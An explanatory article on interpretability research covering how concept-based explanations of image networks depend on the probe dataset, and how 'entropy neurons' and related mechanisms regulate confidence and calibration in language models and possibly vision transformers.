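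Other methods were just as sensitive to the choice of pictures. NetDissect, for example, labels individual neurons with the concept that activates them most. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons using both ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of them got very different labels. One neuron was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The mix of pictures probably matters, since dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures.

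For example, suppose most of the pictures without spouts show soap dispensers. The fitted classifier may then learn that a pump is evidence against a spout, which could change the "spout" direction from 1, 0 and 0 to 0.8, 0 and −0.6. With the same network and the same pictures, the teapot beside the dispenser would score 0.6 instead of 3, which is lower than the faint teapot's 1.2.

Two directions with a low cosine can still rank ordinary images in much the same order if the features tend to rise and fall together. A direct test would compare the two rankings on a third collection of images. Until someone does this for a given network, a concept score is safest to use on images like those that produced it, as Ramaswamy and colleagues also recommend.

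Ramaswamy and colleagues also object that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. Explaining "bathroom" in terms of toilets and showers assumes that the network can recognise those objects and uses them to recognise the room. To test this assumption, they trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from a ResNet-18's features. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when pictures containing the concept rank above the others, and normalised it so that common and rare concepts could be compared.

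| | Normalised average precision |
|---|---|
| Scene classes, median | 37.5% |
| Concepts used to explain scenes, median | 7.6% |
| Bathroom | 43.3% |
| Toilet | 39.9% |
| Shower | 18.8% |
| Countertop | 12.6% |
| Bathtub | 11.1% |
| Screen door | 9.6% |

For a collection of bird photographs the gap was even wider, with a median of 65.9% for the species and 2.3% for the concepts, which suggests that networks often don't use the named parts to identify the class. But the comparison favours the classes, because training had adjusted a whole network to recognise scenes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on fixed features. A small bathtub in the corner may also have little effect on features that summarise the entire picture, even if earlier layers detected it. The results show that these concepts are hard to detect from the final features, so a low concept score is difficult to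 interpret.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Measuring a network's activity can show that confidence and evidence diverge, but changing the activity tests more directly whether the network sets them separately. The clearest such experiments use language models, whose confidence is the probability of the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word).

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines a small group of neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output. High entropy means low confidence. These neurons have large output weights, which usually indicates importance, but they have almost no direct effect on the difference between any two logits.

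They work through the model's last two steps. The model holds its final state as a vector x. Layer normalisation divides x by its spread, and a matrix W then converts the result into logits:

logits = W · (x / spread of x)

A few directions in x have almost no direct effect on the logits, because W maps them to almost zero. GPT-2 Small (2019) has about a dozen of these among its 768 directions. Entropy neurons write mainly into them. Their output has little direct effect on the logits, but it makes x longer, so the normalisation divides the rest of x by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

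Suppose the useful part of x has length 3, and the entropy neurons add a part of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so every logit shrinks to 3/5 of its value. The teapot's logits of 5, 2 and 1 would become 3, 1.2 and 0.6, and the confidence would fall from 0.94 to 0.80. This is temperature scaling with T = 5/3, except that it happens inside the network and the temperature can differ for every input.

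To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the experiment with the normalisation's divisor held constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it removed most of the effect for six entropy neurons, so that part of the effect must have come through the rescaling. In LLaMA2 7B, a larger model, fixing the activations of entropy neurons changed the entropy considerably but seldom changed the most probable token.

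When the second half of a passage repeats the first, a language model can predict it with near-certainty by copying. Stolfo and colleagues kept one entropy neuron from rising above its usual level during the repetition. The output's entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Lower confidence slightly increases the model's loss when its answer is right, but prevents a large loss when it would otherwise be confidently wrong. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition also reduced the neuron's activity, so the neuron depends partly on those heads.

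The same paper describes a second group, token frequency neurons, which move the output distribution towards or away from the tokens' overall frequencies. Without information from the context, a model does best by predicting tokens according to these frequencies, so moving towards them lowers confidence. These neurons change different logits by different amounts, so they don't simply rescale the output.

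### How separate the two are

The rescaling explains only part of the entropy neurons' effect: about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that the neurons sometimes affect the answer too. They gave models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". When they fixed the entropy neurons at their average activation, Phi-1.5 changed its answer from "English" to "Japanese".

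Such changes were rare. When Phi-1.5 had originally answered from its own knowledge, it switched to the false statement in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the researchers fixed random neurons instead. When it had given a third answer, it switched in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Rescaling the logits would not change which one is largest, so the neurons must also do something else. But more than 96% of the answers in each group kept the same source, which fits the idea that the neurons mainly control confidence.

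Mechanisms other than entropy neurons also affect a model's confidence. Training a base model further to make it a helpful assistant changes its confidence, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons before and after this training. It concluded that these neurons can't explain the change.

In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) looked for other causes by converting the state after each layer into logits, as if the model had stopped there. On multiple-choice questions, Phi-2's accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. Its ECE kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell over the last three layers, so its confidence was still changing after its answers had mostly settled. Removing the directions that the final matrix nearly ignores had little effect on ECE, which suggests that the late fall in ECE probably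 doesn't depend much on entropy neurons.

Joshi and colleagues averaged the changes that the last three layers make to the state, and added a small amount of this average back in. This lowered ECE without reducing accuracy, even on questions from other subjects, but the same direction did not work in Mistral or LLaMA-2. Readings from the earlier layers also need care. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) notes that the top token in middle layers is often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter.

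Models can also express confidence in words, and this stated confidence also seems partly separate from the answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training a model to give calibrated statements made it less confident in its errors without making its reasoning less accurate. The changes appeared mainly in the late layers, which suggests that the model already had a signal of its own reliability and that training made its stated confidence reflect that signal better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes directions that shift a model's stated confidence when researchers add them to its activations.

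Changing some internal signals affects both a model's answers and its confidence. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained small networks to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer would be correct, then shifted the activations towards "correct". Both accuracy and calibration improved in all three models it tested. This is compatible with the results on entropy neurons, which show that confidence can change without the answer changing, not that it always does.

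### From language models to image classifiers

These experiments used language models, and image classifiers may behave differently. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and Zhang in which image networks were better calibrated in their middle layers than at the end, the reverse of the pattern in Phi-2. Wang and Zhang also used a different method, training a new classifier on each layer instead of using the network's own last step.

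Entropy neurons depend on normalisation just before the last layer and on directions in feature space that the last layer ignores. Vision transformers usually have this normalisation, and any classifier with fewer classes than features has such directions. With 768 features and ten classes, for example, there are at least 758. A vision transformer could therefore regulate its confidence in the same way, although Stolfo and colleagues did not test one.

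A standard ResNet could not use entropy neurons to lower its confidence, because it has no normalisation just before its output layer. Extra activity in a direction which that layer ignores would leave every logit unchanged. This difference also affects what feature length can measure. Scaling up all of a ResNet's final features raises its confidence, but in a network with entropy neurons, a longer vector before the normalisation can mean that these neurons are lowering the network's confidence.
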